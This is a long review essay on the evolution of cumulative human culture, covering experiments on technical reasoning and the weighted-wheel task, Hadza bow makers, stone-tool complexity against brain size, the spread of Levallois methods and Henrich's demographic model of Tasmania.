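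Sharing knowledge also gives people a reason to stay on good terms, so Pinker expects intelligence, language and cooperation to have evolved together, each making the others more valuable. According to a summary in Why Evolution Is True's *Did humans evolve to fill a “cognitive niche”?* (2010), they would have evolved along with skilful hands, a long childhood for learning and a long life for using what was learned. Pinker cites the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's finding that men in foraging societies do not produce as much food as they eat until about 18, and are most productive in their early thirties. This is good evidence that hunting takes years to learn, but it doesn't show whether boys learn mainly by reasoning or by copying.

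On this view, culture is mostly a store of things that people have worked out. Pinker's supporters can therefore answer the story of Franklin's crew, who starved where the Inuit lived well. They can say that two winters were too short to rediscover what other people had found over centuries, however well the crew could reason, and that the story doesn't show how people acquired that knowledge in the first place.

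Poisonous plants are a harder case. Pinker counts detoxifying them as an achievement of reasoning, while Henrich uses manioc to argue that people can follow a good method without knowing why it works. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts Henrich's point but argues that such a method is safe only while conditions stay the same. A cook who runs out of a usual material or moves somewhere new will often need to know what a step does to find a substitute for it. People who spread into deserts and the Arctic must have faced this problem repeatedly.

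### Whether copying needs understanding

Boyd and colleagues say that nobody is clever enough to work out everything needed to survive in even one habitat. Osiurak and Reynaud (2019), in *The elephant in the room*, agree, but add that everyone is clever enough to learn each piece of it. An individual without that ability could live among skilled toolmakers and gain nothing from them. Osiurak and Reynaud call this ability technical reasoning and define it as reasoning about the physical properties of objects.

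Their example is cutting a tomato. A person starts from the principle, learned through experience, that something hard, thin and sharp can divide something softer and thicker. The person then looks for an object sharp enough for this tomato and imagines it passing through. A separate system in the brain works out how to move the hand. If the blade slips, the person reasons again and changes the angle or the tool. The same principle applies to sawing a board, or to using a tool the person has never seen.

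Unlike Pinker's cause-and-effect reasoning, technical reasoning applies only to the physical world. Osiurak and Reynaud locate it mainly in the left inferior parietal lobe, a region above and behind the left ear. Some of their evidence comes from people with semantic dementia, a disease that damages the temporal lobes. These patients lose much of their knowledge of what familiar tools are for, but some can still use tools fairly well. Brain damage can impair either this knowledge or the ability to use tools without impairing the other, which suggests that the two are at least partly separate.

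Technical reasoning could help a learner because a demonstration contains far more detail than anyone needs to copy. Someone watching a toolmaker has to judge that the angle of the blow matters and the colour of the stone does not. Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues set out an alternative to the idea that people pass on technology by blind copying in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*. If two learners forget how thick a blade should be, for example, both may arrive at about the right thickness because thinner blades snap and thicker ones cut badly. Their blades would look like faithful copies although neither learner had remembered the original thickness.

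Brain scans give this idea some support. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach* found activity in brain regions linked to technical reasoning while people watched others make tools or teach toolmaking. So people probably reason about tools as they watch, but the scans can't show that they need to do so to learn.

Some philosophers who like the theory doubt that technical reasoning is unique to humans or that cumulative technology requires it. Wild apes and monkeys that crack nuts choose heavier stones for fresh nuts and lighter ones for dry nuts. Osiurak and Reynaud reply that other animals may understand some visible causes but do not reason about unobservable ones, such as forces. If the difference is only one of degree, though, they need to explain why a little more technical reasoning changed technology so much.

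Individual reasoning may have been enough to produce early technology. In the basket-making experiment described in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, beginners planned and built baskets, and people working alone improved theirs with practice. The paper suggests that someone who found a discarded tool beside scraps of food could work out what it was for and how to make another, though it says this becomes implausible for objects whose workings are hard to see. Early hominins may therefore have understood most of what they made, even if their descendants did not.

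### The weighted wheel

The best-known experiment on whether technology can improve without understanding took place in Lille, France. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi, who published it in 2019, asked students to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a sloping one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 possible arrangements.

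For a balanced wheel that rolls without slipping or friction, the speed v after it has dropped a height h is given by

v² = 2gh / (1 + I/(mr²))

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, m is the wheel's mass and r is the radius of the axle that rolls on the rails. I is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to set the wheel spinning. It grows with the square of each weight's distance from the axle, so moving the weights inwards makes the wheel faster. But moving the top weight outwards, or the top and right weights together, gives the wheel a better start. The best design balances the two effects.

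The students worked in 14 chains of five, and each student had five tries. Everyone after the first person in a chain saw the last two arrangements the previous person had tried, and their speeds. Students earned money for their own wheels and for the next person's, so they had a reason to leave good examples.

The average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth, which cut the time to cover the metre from about 29 seconds to 25. The fastest possible speed was about 154 metres an hour, so the chains achieved roughly 70 per cent of the improvement still possible after the first person.

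After their five tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether there was no difference. Half the questions tested moment of inertia and half the position of the centre of mass. The first students in the chains got 4.60 right on average, and the fifth students got 4.47. Guessing would have given 3.3. The students' understanding had not measurably improved along the chains, even though the wheels had improved a lot.

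In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory of the wheel for the next person. The wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six received one that covered both inertia and the centre of mass. Fifteen received one about inertia alone, 17 one about the centre of mass alone, and 18 one that covered neither. Students who inherited a theory of one effect understood that effect better and the other worse, apparently because they stopped trying wheels from which they could have learned about the other.

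Osiurak's group in Lyon thought the understanding test was flawed. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the group's paper, explains that "no difference" was never the right answer. If students expected the three answers to be correct about equally often, they would have wasted about a third of their choices on it. The criticism is reasonable, but every student had this option, so it would have lowered scores all along the chain. It could have hidden a small improvement in understanding, but not easily a large one.

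For *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) built their own wheel, wrote longer tests without that option and added people who answered the questions without ever using the wheel. They found that understanding did increase along the chains as the wheels got faster. People who had worked with a wheel also understood it better than those who had not, even when they had inherited nothing from earlier participants.

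This result shows that improvement and understanding can rise together, but not that understanding caused the improvement. The fifth person in a chain inherits a better wheel than the first and could learn the principle by looking at it, in which case the better design would have produced the understanding. To test whether understanding improves designs, an experimenter would have to change how well people understand the wheel without showing them better wheels, and then see whether their designs improve.

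In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated the task in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. Speeds rose as before. Participants also took a ten-question test like the one in Lille, but without the "no difference" option. Their scores rose slightly but were unrelated to the speed of their wheels. The researchers also marked each participant's written theory from 0 to 4. These marks rose by about 0.4 per person over the first four people in a chain, and people with faster wheels tended to write better theories. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

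The written theories do not measure reasoning alone either, because each writer after the first had read a predecessor's theory. Some of the improvement may have come from copying a good sentence and adding to it. If so, the explanations were a case of cumulative culture, and understanding can build up in the same way as tools. In Lille, too, students at the end of the chains understood the wheel slightly better if theories had been passed along.

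The Gothenburg team also tried passing on each person's best two wheels instead of the last two. This should have helped if selective copying drove the improvement, but it made no clear difference. With only six chains in each version of the task, the team could have missed a moderate effect.

All three teams used a task that people can do well by guessing. A chain makes 25 tries in total, and the best of 25 random arrangements would, on average, beat about 96 per cent of all the arrangements. The students also favoured wheels with the centre of mass in the middle or towards the upper right, which is where it should be, and Derex and colleagues accept that this sped up progress. So their experiment shows that a design can improve without any gain in explicit understanding, but it does not show that the design would have improved as fast among people with no intuition about how wheels move.

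Högberg and colleagues doubt that the task reveals much about human evolution. Participants chose positions on a computer and never touched the wheel, and some were surprised to learn that there was a real one in front of them. They had also studied physics at school. By contrast, a forager who makes a bow has handled wood and string since childhood and depends on the bow for food.

### What Hadza bow makers know

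Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021), in *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology*, studied the question among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who get most of their meat by hunting with bows they make themselves. *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (ASU News, 2021) reports that more than 95 per cent of Hadza men own a bow, and that boys as young as three start making their own, imitating their elders. Jacob Harris and Brian Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps.

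They asked how changing one feature of a bow would affect the speed of the arrow or the noise of the bow. One question was about draw weight, the force needed to pull the string back, and another was about brace height, the distance between the string and the inside of the bow. A larger brace height generally makes the arrow slower because the string pushes it over a shorter distance. The team compared the answers with results from engineering research and experiments on bows.

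The bow makers understood some of these trade-offs but not others, and some of their choices seemed to follow custom more than any attempt to improve performance. The team found no statistical evidence that older men knew more about causes than younger ones, or that a few experts knew much more than everyone else. The age result is surprising if understanding comes from experience, since a man of 70 has made and shot far more bows than a boy of 15. Either experience teaches little about these trade-offs, or men finish learning about them while young.

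Both sides can use this result. Boyd told ASU News that it suggests relying on accumulated culture more than on individual expertise has deep evolutionary roots. Harris stressed that some features of Hadza bows and arrows were associated with causal knowledge, and said that the two theories need not exclude each other.

The interviews are a limited test of the reasoning view for two reasons. First, they measured what today's makers know, but the bow was designed by people who lived long ago, and a person can use an invention without knowing what its inventor knew. Second, they measured only knowledge that people could put into words. Osiurak and Reynaud hold that mechanical knowledge is mostly wordless, so a man who answers a question about brace height wrongly might still string his bow at a sensible height. This may well be true, but it makes their theory harder to test. Right answers should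 not count much in favour of technical reasoning if wrong answers do not count against it. A better test would be to have bow makers fix badly made bows and to record what they change.

### Knowing what things are for

A person who knows that sharp stones cut and plant fibres bind can think of tying a stone to a stick without knowing why either fact is true. Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025), in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, call this semantic knowledge, which they define as the associations between concepts and their properties and functions. Most models of cultural evolution treat new ideas as more or less random. Yaman and colleagues asked what changes if inventors know roughly what things are for.

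They first built a computer model with 100 simulated individuals. Each starts with six basic items and tries to make new ones by combining up to three at a time. Only a few combinations work, but every new item can become an ingredient in later ones. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, from 285 with ten items to 23,425 with 50.

In each generation, every individual makes ten attempts. Some can learn from others by copying a recipe from the most successful member of the population, if they already have the ingredients. Some have semantic knowledge, which the model represents with a small neural network that learns from successful recipes. The network places items close together in an abstract space if they have worked in similar recipes. If red paint works on a log, for example, and blue paint lies near red paint, the individual becomes more likely to try blue paint on a log.

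At the end of each generation, some individuals die and the children of more successful individuals replace them. A child inherits its parent's network but starts with only the six basic items, so it has to make everything else again.

Semantic knowledge alone increased the number of different items in the population about as much as social learning alone. With both, the population had about twice as many items as with social learning alone. Copied recipes gave the networks more examples to learn from, and better networks led to more discoveries for others to copy. When Yaman and colleagues let different types of individual compete, those with both abilities soon became the majority.

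The model shows that the two abilities can reinforce each other, but its simulated world makes this result more likely. Its recipes come from an earlier game by Derex and Boyd, in which similar items often have similar uses, so a network that generalises from similarity will do well. It would do worse in a world full of exceptions such as bitter manioc, which people who know that boiling makes food safe would wrongly expect to be safe once boiled.

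Yaman and colleagues then gave the same kind of task to 1,243 people online. Half saw pictures of real things such as stones and branches, and the rest saw abstract symbols. The same recipes worked in both versions. People played for about ten minutes, either alone or in groups of six who could look at one another's discoveries, and earned more money for finding more items.

Groups with pictures discovered about 1.7 times as many different items as groups with symbols. With symbols, neither groups nor people playing alone did better than computer programs that combined items at random, even though group members could learn from each other. The pictures helped most in groups whose members looked at each other's discoveries most often, as the model had predicted. But the groups chose how much to look, so those that looked more may have differed in other ways.

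Yaman and colleagues conclude that human innovation is efficient mainly because of accumulated cultural knowledge, and less because of general intelligence or reasoning. Their experiment does not quite support this. Its symbols remove the knowledge, but they also remove anything to reason about. Nobody could work out by logic that a squiggle and a triangle make an axe, so anyone would have to guess. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning needs material to work on, which Pinker would not deny.

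It also doesn't show what kind of knowledge the pictures supplied. A picture of a stone can remind someone that axes have stone heads, which people learn from others, or that stones are hard and heavy, which anyone learns by picking one up. Osiurak and Reynaud treat these as different kinds of knowledge that depend on different parts of the brain. Players could not handle any objects, as Yaman and colleagues acknowledge, so the task may have made little use of technical reasoning.

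Even so, this is better evidence than the wheel about where new ideas come from, because the experimenters compared people with random guessing. People who knew what things were for tended to combine different kinds, such as a cutter and a handle, rather than choosing blindly, and after a success they tried something similar.

### Where new ideas come from

Few researchers now defend either extreme. Osiurak and Reynaud accept that people pick up technical knowledge far faster from others than by themselves, and Derex and colleagues accept that sensible intuitions speed up improvement. They still disagree about whether accumulation depends on reasoning to supply good ideas, or whether chance variation and selective copying are enough. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* takes the second position and interprets the experiments as showing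 that "all that is needed is selective copying of successful solutions".

Whether chance is enough for culture to accumulate depends on how rare useful ideas are. Suppose one new combination in 100,000 is useful, and 1,000 people each try one a year. If they choose at random, they will find something useful about once a century. If they know enough to avoid 99 per cent of the useless combinations, they will find something about once a year. Chance would be enough in this case, though discoveries would come a hundred times more slowly. If only one combination in a billion were useful, people guessing at random would wait about a million years for each discovery, so some kind of reasoning would be necessary.

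Nobody has measured these odds for a real craft. In the online game, people who played alone with pictures made about 1.4 times as many discoveries as the random programs. That advantage is modest, but the game was short and useful combinations were fairly easy to find. The advantage should be larger where useful combinations are rarer, as long as people's knowledge still helps them find those combinations.

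Real inventions often combine chance and reasoning, as the Greenland kayak keel did. Someone would credit the keel to reasoning if they counted only Jens Reimer's rudder, or to chance if they counted only the younger hunters' clumsy copies.

The two sides also disagree about the order of events. Osiurak and Reynaud argue that an inherited ability for technical reasoning made cumulative technology possible, whereas Boyd and colleagues credit learning from others. People may also reason well about tools partly because they grow up around tools and people who talk about them. The students in Lille, for example, had seen many wheels before they were asked to improve one. None of these experiments can show which came first, because every participant had both a human brain and a human upbringing.

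## Tool complexity and brain size over three million years

Archaeologists can date both stone tools and skulls, so the two records might show whether culture or a better brain came first. Accumulated culture could have driven brain growth if toolmaking was already too complex for one person to invent when brains began to grow. If brains grew well before toolmaking became that complex, something else must have started the growth.

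### Counting the steps in a tool

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured complexity by counting the different steps, or procedural units, in making a tool. ScienceAlert reports that they analysed 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites around the world. Paige's 2022 dissertation, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, contains an earlier version of the study, covering 56 sequences. It lists 33 possible steps, from heating the stone so that it flakes more easily to grinding it. Each step counts once, however often the toolmaker repeated it.

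The oldest toolmaking sequence, from Lomekwi 3, has two steps: resting the core (the block from which the toolmaker strikes flakes) on an anvil and hitting it with a hard hammer. Paige counts seven steps in the sequence from Nyabusosi in Uganda, which dates to about 1.8 million years ago.

1. hitting the core with a hard hammerstone
2. holding the core in the hand
3. turning it between blows
4. striking flakes inwards from around the edge to shape one face
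5. removing a flake that runs past the middle of that face
6. chipping the spot where the next blow will land
7. taking flakes off along the sides to keep the face domed

The longest sequence in the dissertation has 19 steps and comes from a site in Finland about 10,000 years old. Toolmakers there struck long blades from one main surface of the core and used several other surfaces to keep it in shape. They probably used hard and soft hammers, a punch and pressure at different stages, and then trimmed some of the blades.

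Paige and Perreault used the tools of apes, experiments with beginners, and random flaking to estimate how many steps are possible without cumulative culture, and got a range of one to six. Chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire crack nuts with a hammer and an anvil, which counts as two steps. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, use six steps to make and maintain a brush-tipped stick for catching termites. They strip off the leaves, clip the stick to length, split it, fray the end with their teeth, bite the fibres apart, and later pull the worn brush through a closed fist.

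In the random-flaking experiment, Moore and Perston picked each striking point at random from those that would yield a flake, and aimed only to remove large flakes. This produced pieces that looked like handaxes and prepared cores. The longest sequence consisted of the first five steps in the list above, so Nyabusosi differs from random flaking only in the chipped striking spot and the flakes along the sides.

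The archaeological sequences had two to four steps until about 1.8 million years ago. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives a range of four to seven steps from then until about 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 after that. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins depended on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago, in the Middle Pleistocene, because that is when their tools first became significantly more complex than the baselines.

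Two years earlier, Paige had put the crossing at 1.8 million years ago, because Nyabusosi's seven steps exceed the chimpanzees' six. The later date of 600,000 years ago comes largely from requiring a clear margin instead of a single extra step. A clear margin is sensible because the baselines come from a handful of cases, but the later date marks when the evidence becomes strong, and cumulative culture could have begun earlier.

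*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* uses a different kind of evidence to reach a similar date for the earliest cumulative culture, between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. It relies on experiments suggesting that people can hardly learn to make the tools of that time, such as stone points fixed to shafts, alone or just by watching.

### Neanderthals and the common ancestor

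Paige and Perreault suggest that cumulative culture may have begun before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated. In the dissertation, six Neanderthal toolmaking sequences have 9 to 13 steps, with a median of 10.5. Eleven *Homo sapiens* sequences from before 12,000 years ago have 7 to 15 steps, with a median of 10. If both species could maintain sequences of similar length, the simplest explanation is that they inherited the ability from a common ancestor.

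However, seventeen sequences are enough to detect only a large difference. Paige also counted the kinds of tools and cores at 122 sites. The median was 6.5 for Neanderthals and their close relative *Homo heidelbergensis*, and eight for *Homo sapiens*. Paige calls this difference not significant, but most researchers would call the reported p-value of 0.02 significant. Modern humans may therefore have had a wider range of techniques even if no single technique was longer.

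The dates do not settle the matter either, because geneticists disagree about whether the two lineages split before or after 600,000 years ago. If the lineages split before then, they may have developed long sequences separately or learned them from each other.

### What the count misses

The dissertation includes 12 sequences from before about 770,000 years ago, or one for every 210,000 years, and 44 from after that, or one for every 17,500 years. If some population a million years ago had made complex tools for a few thousand years, the sample would almost certainly not include its tools.

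Paige tested how much uneven sampling matters by estimating when the maximum number of steps began to rise faster. With the original data, there was a 90 per cent probability that this happened between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. Paige then kept only about three of the later sequences, so that both periods were equally well sampled. The range widened to almost the whole record, from 3.39 million years ago to the present, although the last million years remained the most likely time. This weakens the case for a sudden acceleration. It has less effect on the claim that typical tools became more complex, because the median also doubled, from five steps to ten, and the number of sites affects a median much less than a maximum.

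Some of the long sequences may also be composites, because Paige counted every step reported at a site, even for different tools, and one layer can contain the work of many generations. If one group made handaxes in eight steps, another made blades in eight, and the two shared three steps, the site would score 13. Paige pooled the chimpanzees' steps in the same way, which makes the comparison fairer, but pooling can still raise the count more at sites with many kinds of tools.

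A longer sequence should be harder to pass on if the learner has to get every step right. Someone who gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete a seven-step sequence correctly 48 per cent of the time, but an 18-step sequence only 15 per cent of the time. To do as well with 18 steps as with seven, the learner would have to get each step right 96 per cent of the time. But a learner who can see that a blow has failed can try again, so mistakes need not add up like this. Steps also differ in difficulty. Hitting a core with a hammerstone counts as one step, although beginners take a long time to learn the right angle and force.

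*Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* argues for measuring how much the steps depend on one another instead. It finds four nested levels of action in the earliest flaking and six in late handaxe-making, because the later toolmakers prepared the striking spot as a subtask. The choice of measure affects how complexity appears to change over time. Paige cites a study by Muller and colleagues that found the most deeply nested sequences in Levallois toolmaking, a prepared-core method that Neanderthals also used, rather than in later blade-making.

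The baselines may also underestimate what a hominin could invent alone. A hominin of 600,000 years ago had a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, and could probably have invented more. Modern beginners have large enough brains, but experiments give them only hours or days to practise, while a hominin had a lifetime. Individuals could therefore have invented sequences slightly above the baseline on their own. This is much less plausible for sequences of 15 or 18 steps, which few people today could work out unaided.

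Finally, most early technology was probably not stone. In Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*, Alex Mesoudi, who did not take part in the study, says that wooden structures, ropes or nets could be older and have left no trace. Paige and Perreault accept that early hominins may have used cumulative culture for foraging or social life in ways archaeologists cannot see. Such missing evidence could only make the estimated start of cumulative culture earlier.

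Stone tools reflect almost none of the recent growth in technology. People invented farming, metalworking and writing after about 12,000 years ago, but the median stone toolmaking sequence in the dissertation rises only from 10 steps to 11.5 in that period.

### A million years of handaxes

Hominins made handaxes, their main tool, for more than a million years and improved them little in that time. This is odd if they could keep and build on improvements.

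Handaxes may have stayed the same because each generation of hominins could rediscover how to make them. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* argues that early stone tools lay within the "zone of latent solutions", meaning the things an individual of that species could work out alone. Seeing others use a tool might make an individual more likely to work out how to make one without copying the method. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* argues the same about the first flaked tools.

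Other archaeologists draw the opposite conclusion, that a form could last so long only if hominins copied it accurately. But accurate copying alone would not keep the form constant. Suppose each toolmaker's handaxes differ randomly in length from the teacher's, by 3 per cent on average. These errors grow with the square root of the number of generations, so a typical lineage would drift by about 30 per cent in 100 generations, and a million years is some 40,000 generations. Something else must have limited the variation, such as the size of the hand or the need for a long cutting edge. Those limits would also apply to hominins who invented the tool afresh, so the constancy of handaxes is poor evidence for either side.

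*A continuous record of early human stone tool production* reports no clear break in early African toolmaking. This continuity does not settle the question either, because it could reflect an unbroken chain of teachers or a skill that was easy to reinvent.

It is also possible that hominins had cumulative culture but their stock of techniques had levelled off. Paige suggests that early hominins had too short a childhood to master harder methods, and hands less suited to delicate work. On this account, toolmaking could not advance until bodies or brains changed, or people found a better way to teach.

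Handaxes also changed in some ways, although one word covers them all. At Boxgrove in England, about 500,000 years ago, toolmakers used a nine-step sequence to thin handaxes and resharpen them with a blow across the edge. Paige cites an experiment suggesting that modern people need over a hundred hours of practice and spoken instruction to make handaxes like these. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* describes handaxes from Jaljulia in Israel from which toolmakers had struck a large planned flake, as they would from a prepared core. The paper interprets this as early cumulative culture because the toolmakers put an old form to a new technical use.

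### How the brain grew

*Australopithecus*, the best-known hominin of three million years ago, had a brain of about 450 ml, much like a great ape's, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* found from 193 fossils that brains grew very slowly until about two million years ago, when they were still close to 500 ml. Brains then grew in *Homo* but not in *Paranthropus*, a side branch with massive jaws. *Homo erectus* averaged roughly 900 to 1,000 ml, and Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* about 1,350 to 1,500 ml.

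Researchers disagree about whether this growth was steady. Gingerich's two bursts of growth, separated by a long standstill, suggest it was not. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* compared several models of how brain size changed relative to body size. In the best-fitting model, growth had a consistent direction and sped up over time. By the paper's scores, this model has about 80 times as much support as a model of random change, but only twice as much as one with acceleration and no consistent direction.

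In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) found that brains grew mainly within species, rather than through larger-brained species replacing smaller-brained ones, and that they grew faster in more recent species. This matters for the cultural explanation because feedback between learning and brain size would work within a population, generation by generation. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues that such feedback should have produced smooth growth, whereas the fossils often show long periods without change.

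Part of this dispute is about how to classify skulls into species. If researchers assign a long series of skulls to one species, any growth in brain size along the series counts as change within that species, but if they divide the series among three species, some of that growth becomes a difference between species. Feedback within a population also wouldn't have to be smooth, since it could stall whenever food ran short or there was little new to learn.

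Gingerich also estimated that average brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations per generation, up or down, which is ordinary for animals that biologists study today. If the standard deviation is about 10 per cent of the average, steady increases at that rate would have tripled brain size in about 75 generations, or 2,000 years. The tripling took over two million years, so nearly all the changes must have cancelled out. Brains could have evolved much faster than they did, and for most of that time the benefits of a larger brain seem not to have outweighed its drawbacks.

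### Which came first

Tools and brains follow much the same timetable.

| Period | Steps in a sequence | Brain size |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 | near 500 ml; growth begins about 2.0 million years ago |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | grows until 1.5 million years ago, then level until 700,000 years ago |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 | grows again, to about 1,350 to 1,500 ml |

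About half the growth in brain volume, from 450 ml to nearly 1,000, came before tools clearly exceeded the baselines. If Paige and Perreault's date is roughly right, cumulative culture cannot explain that half, and the remaining explanations are ordinary social learning or better food. Defenders of the cultural explanation can also argue that technology in wood or fibre has been lost, but nobody has evidence of any from two million years ago.

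The later growth is harder to interpret because the dates are imprecise. Gingerich dates its start to about 700,000 years ago, and the long sequences begin about 600,000 years ago. But he grouped the fossils into 100,000-year intervals, and the date for the tools is even less precise, so the long sequences could easily have come first.

Brain size and tool complexity may also have risen together because of a third factor, such as the control of fire. ASU News reports consistent evidence of controlled fire and hearths at Middle Pleistocene sites. Cooked food would have helped to feed a larger brain, and evenings around a fire would have given people more time to teach.

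Experiments with living toolmakers show how toolmaking and the brain could have affected each other. Key describes work in which people whose wiring beneath the left frontal lobe differed in a certain way made handaxes more skilfully, so natural selection could have favoured brains suited to toolmaking. Training also changed the connections between the frontal and parietal regions, so a difference between the brains of toolmakers and other people can be a result of learning as well as a cause of skill.

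Two small-brained species show that brain size is not a simple measure of ability. *Homo floresiensis* had a brain of about 430 ml and still made stone tools less than 100,000 years ago. *Homo naledi*, in southern Africa, had a brain of 465 to 610 ml and survived until roughly the time of the first *Homo sapiens*. Hominins could therefore survive for a very long time without the general increase in brain size. However, neither species is known for toolmaking of 15 or 18 steps, so they do not show that a small brain was enough for that.

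### Shared tools and shared genes

The Levallois method, which produces stone tools from prepared cores, can be used to test whether a change in technology marks a change in the people who made it. Hominins in both Africa and Europe were using the method by about 300,000 years ago, and it later became typical of Neanderthals.

In 2026 the geneticist David Reich proposed that an expanding African population had brought the Neanderthals Levallois flaking, greater use of fire and better ways of attaching handles to tools, along with its genes. The genetic part of the proposal has good support. About 250,000 years ago, African relatives of modern humans had children with Neanderthals, and later Neanderthals inherited from them about 6 per cent of their genome and all of their mitochondrial DNA and Y chromosomes. Robert Foley and Marta Lahr had made a similar proposal in 1997, when archaeologists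 knew much less about Asia.

The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks, in *Did Levallois tools make Neanderthals human?*, accepts that the populations mixed and agrees that ideas probably travelled with genes. But he points out that Denisovans made Levallois tools too, and they seem to have had less African ancestry of this kind than Neanderthals. At Denisova Cave in Siberia, layers from about 250,000 to 200,000 years ago contain both Levallois cores and Denisovan DNA. At Attirampakkam in India, Levallois toolmaking began about 385,000 years ago, too early to have arrived with the expansion that Reich dates to around 300,000 years ago. Nobody knows which hominins lived there. On current evidence the tools spread further than the genes, though Hawks allows that geneticists may yet find more African ancestry in Denisovans.

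Hominins could have come to share the method by learning it from neighbours, by inventing it more than once, or by inheriting it from common ancestors. Repeated invention is plausible, at least for the simplest versions, because Moore and Perston produced something similar by random flaking.

Paige tested how well stone tools indicate ancestry in two cases where other evidence had established who moved where. Between about 1200 and 1300 CE, Ancestral Puebloan people moved from northern Arizona into the centre of the state. Their stone toolmaking there resembled that of their new neighbours at least as much as that of their old homeland. In the Pacific, Polynesians changed their toolmaking so quickly that it often resembled that of unrelated peoples more than that of other Austronesian speakers. If stone tools are a poor guide to ancestry after a few centuries or millennia, they are unlikely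 to be a good one after 300,000 years.

This also limits what we can conclude from the similar step counts of Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. Their tools may have been equally complex partly because they learned from each other, not only because both inherited the ability from a common ancestor. Still, Neanderthals must have been able to learn any difficult technique they took up, whether they already had that ability or got some of it from the African genes.

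If it did come with those genes, geneticists may have been searching among the wrong variants. Hawks notes that most searches for the genes that made modern humans distinctive look for variants that living people have and Neanderthals lacked. Those searches would miss an important variant that arose in Africa and then spread to the Neanderthals.

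## Whether population size and contact set the pace of innovation

People in southern Africa took up techniques such as pressure-flaked spearheads and later dropped them. A change in the brain can't easily explain this, but a change in the number of people who learn from one another might, since that number can rise and fall over a few thousand years. The collective brain is the idea that innovation depends on how many people are connected and how well they learn from each other.

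### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, gave this idea its best-known mathematical form. He imagined a skill, such as making nets, at which some people are better than others. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse than that person, but a few end up better through luck, error or experiment. The next generation then copies the best of them.

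Average skill rises if the best person's lead over the average is larger than what learners typically lose in copying. Henrich described the learners' results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Two numbers define it. The most common result lies a distance α below the skill of the person copied, and β measures how widely the results spread. Among N learners, the best can be expected to stand β ln N above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average learner falls short of the person copied by α − 0.577β, a little less than α, because the few very good results pull the average up. Subtracting the loss from the lead gives the change in average skill per generation:

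change = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Suppose α is 8 and β is 1. With 1,000 learners, the best person is 6.9 units above the average and copying loses 7.4, so average skill falls by about 0.5 units per generation. With 4,000 learners, the best person is 8.3 units above the average, and average skill rises by about 0.9.

Setting the change to zero gives the number of learners needed to maintain the skill:

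N = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The threshold is about 230 people if α/β is 6, about 1,670 if it is 8, and about 4,550 if it is 9. A group that shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000 would therefore lose a skill with a ratio of 8 but keep improving one with a ratio of 6. Henrich's model predicts that small groups lose the skills that are hardest to copy and keep the easy ones.

At a ratio of 8, each learner has about a one in 3,000 chance of surpassing the person copied. In a group of 1,670, at least one learner does so in about 43 per cent of generations, and these gains just offset the losses in the other generations. More variation in learners' results also helps, because it makes a lucky mistake more likely.

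N can differ from the number of people living in a place because it leaves out anyone who never learns the skill and includes people further away whom learners can visit and copy.

### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago rising seas cut them off. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived on the island. Henrich counted only adults of one sex who were young enough to take up new practices, which left about 800 learners for a typical skill.

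The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians on the other side of the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes. Some of the difference arose after the separation. At Rocky Cape, on the Tasmanian coast, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 in layers from 4,000 years ago. Later layers have none. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, which is consistent with the model if making them was an easier skill.

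Cold weather does not explain Tasmania's small toolkit. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego lived further south in a similar maritime climate, and they had bows, barbed spears, seal nets and sewn clothes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. Henrich points out that the Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had regular contact with peoples to the north.

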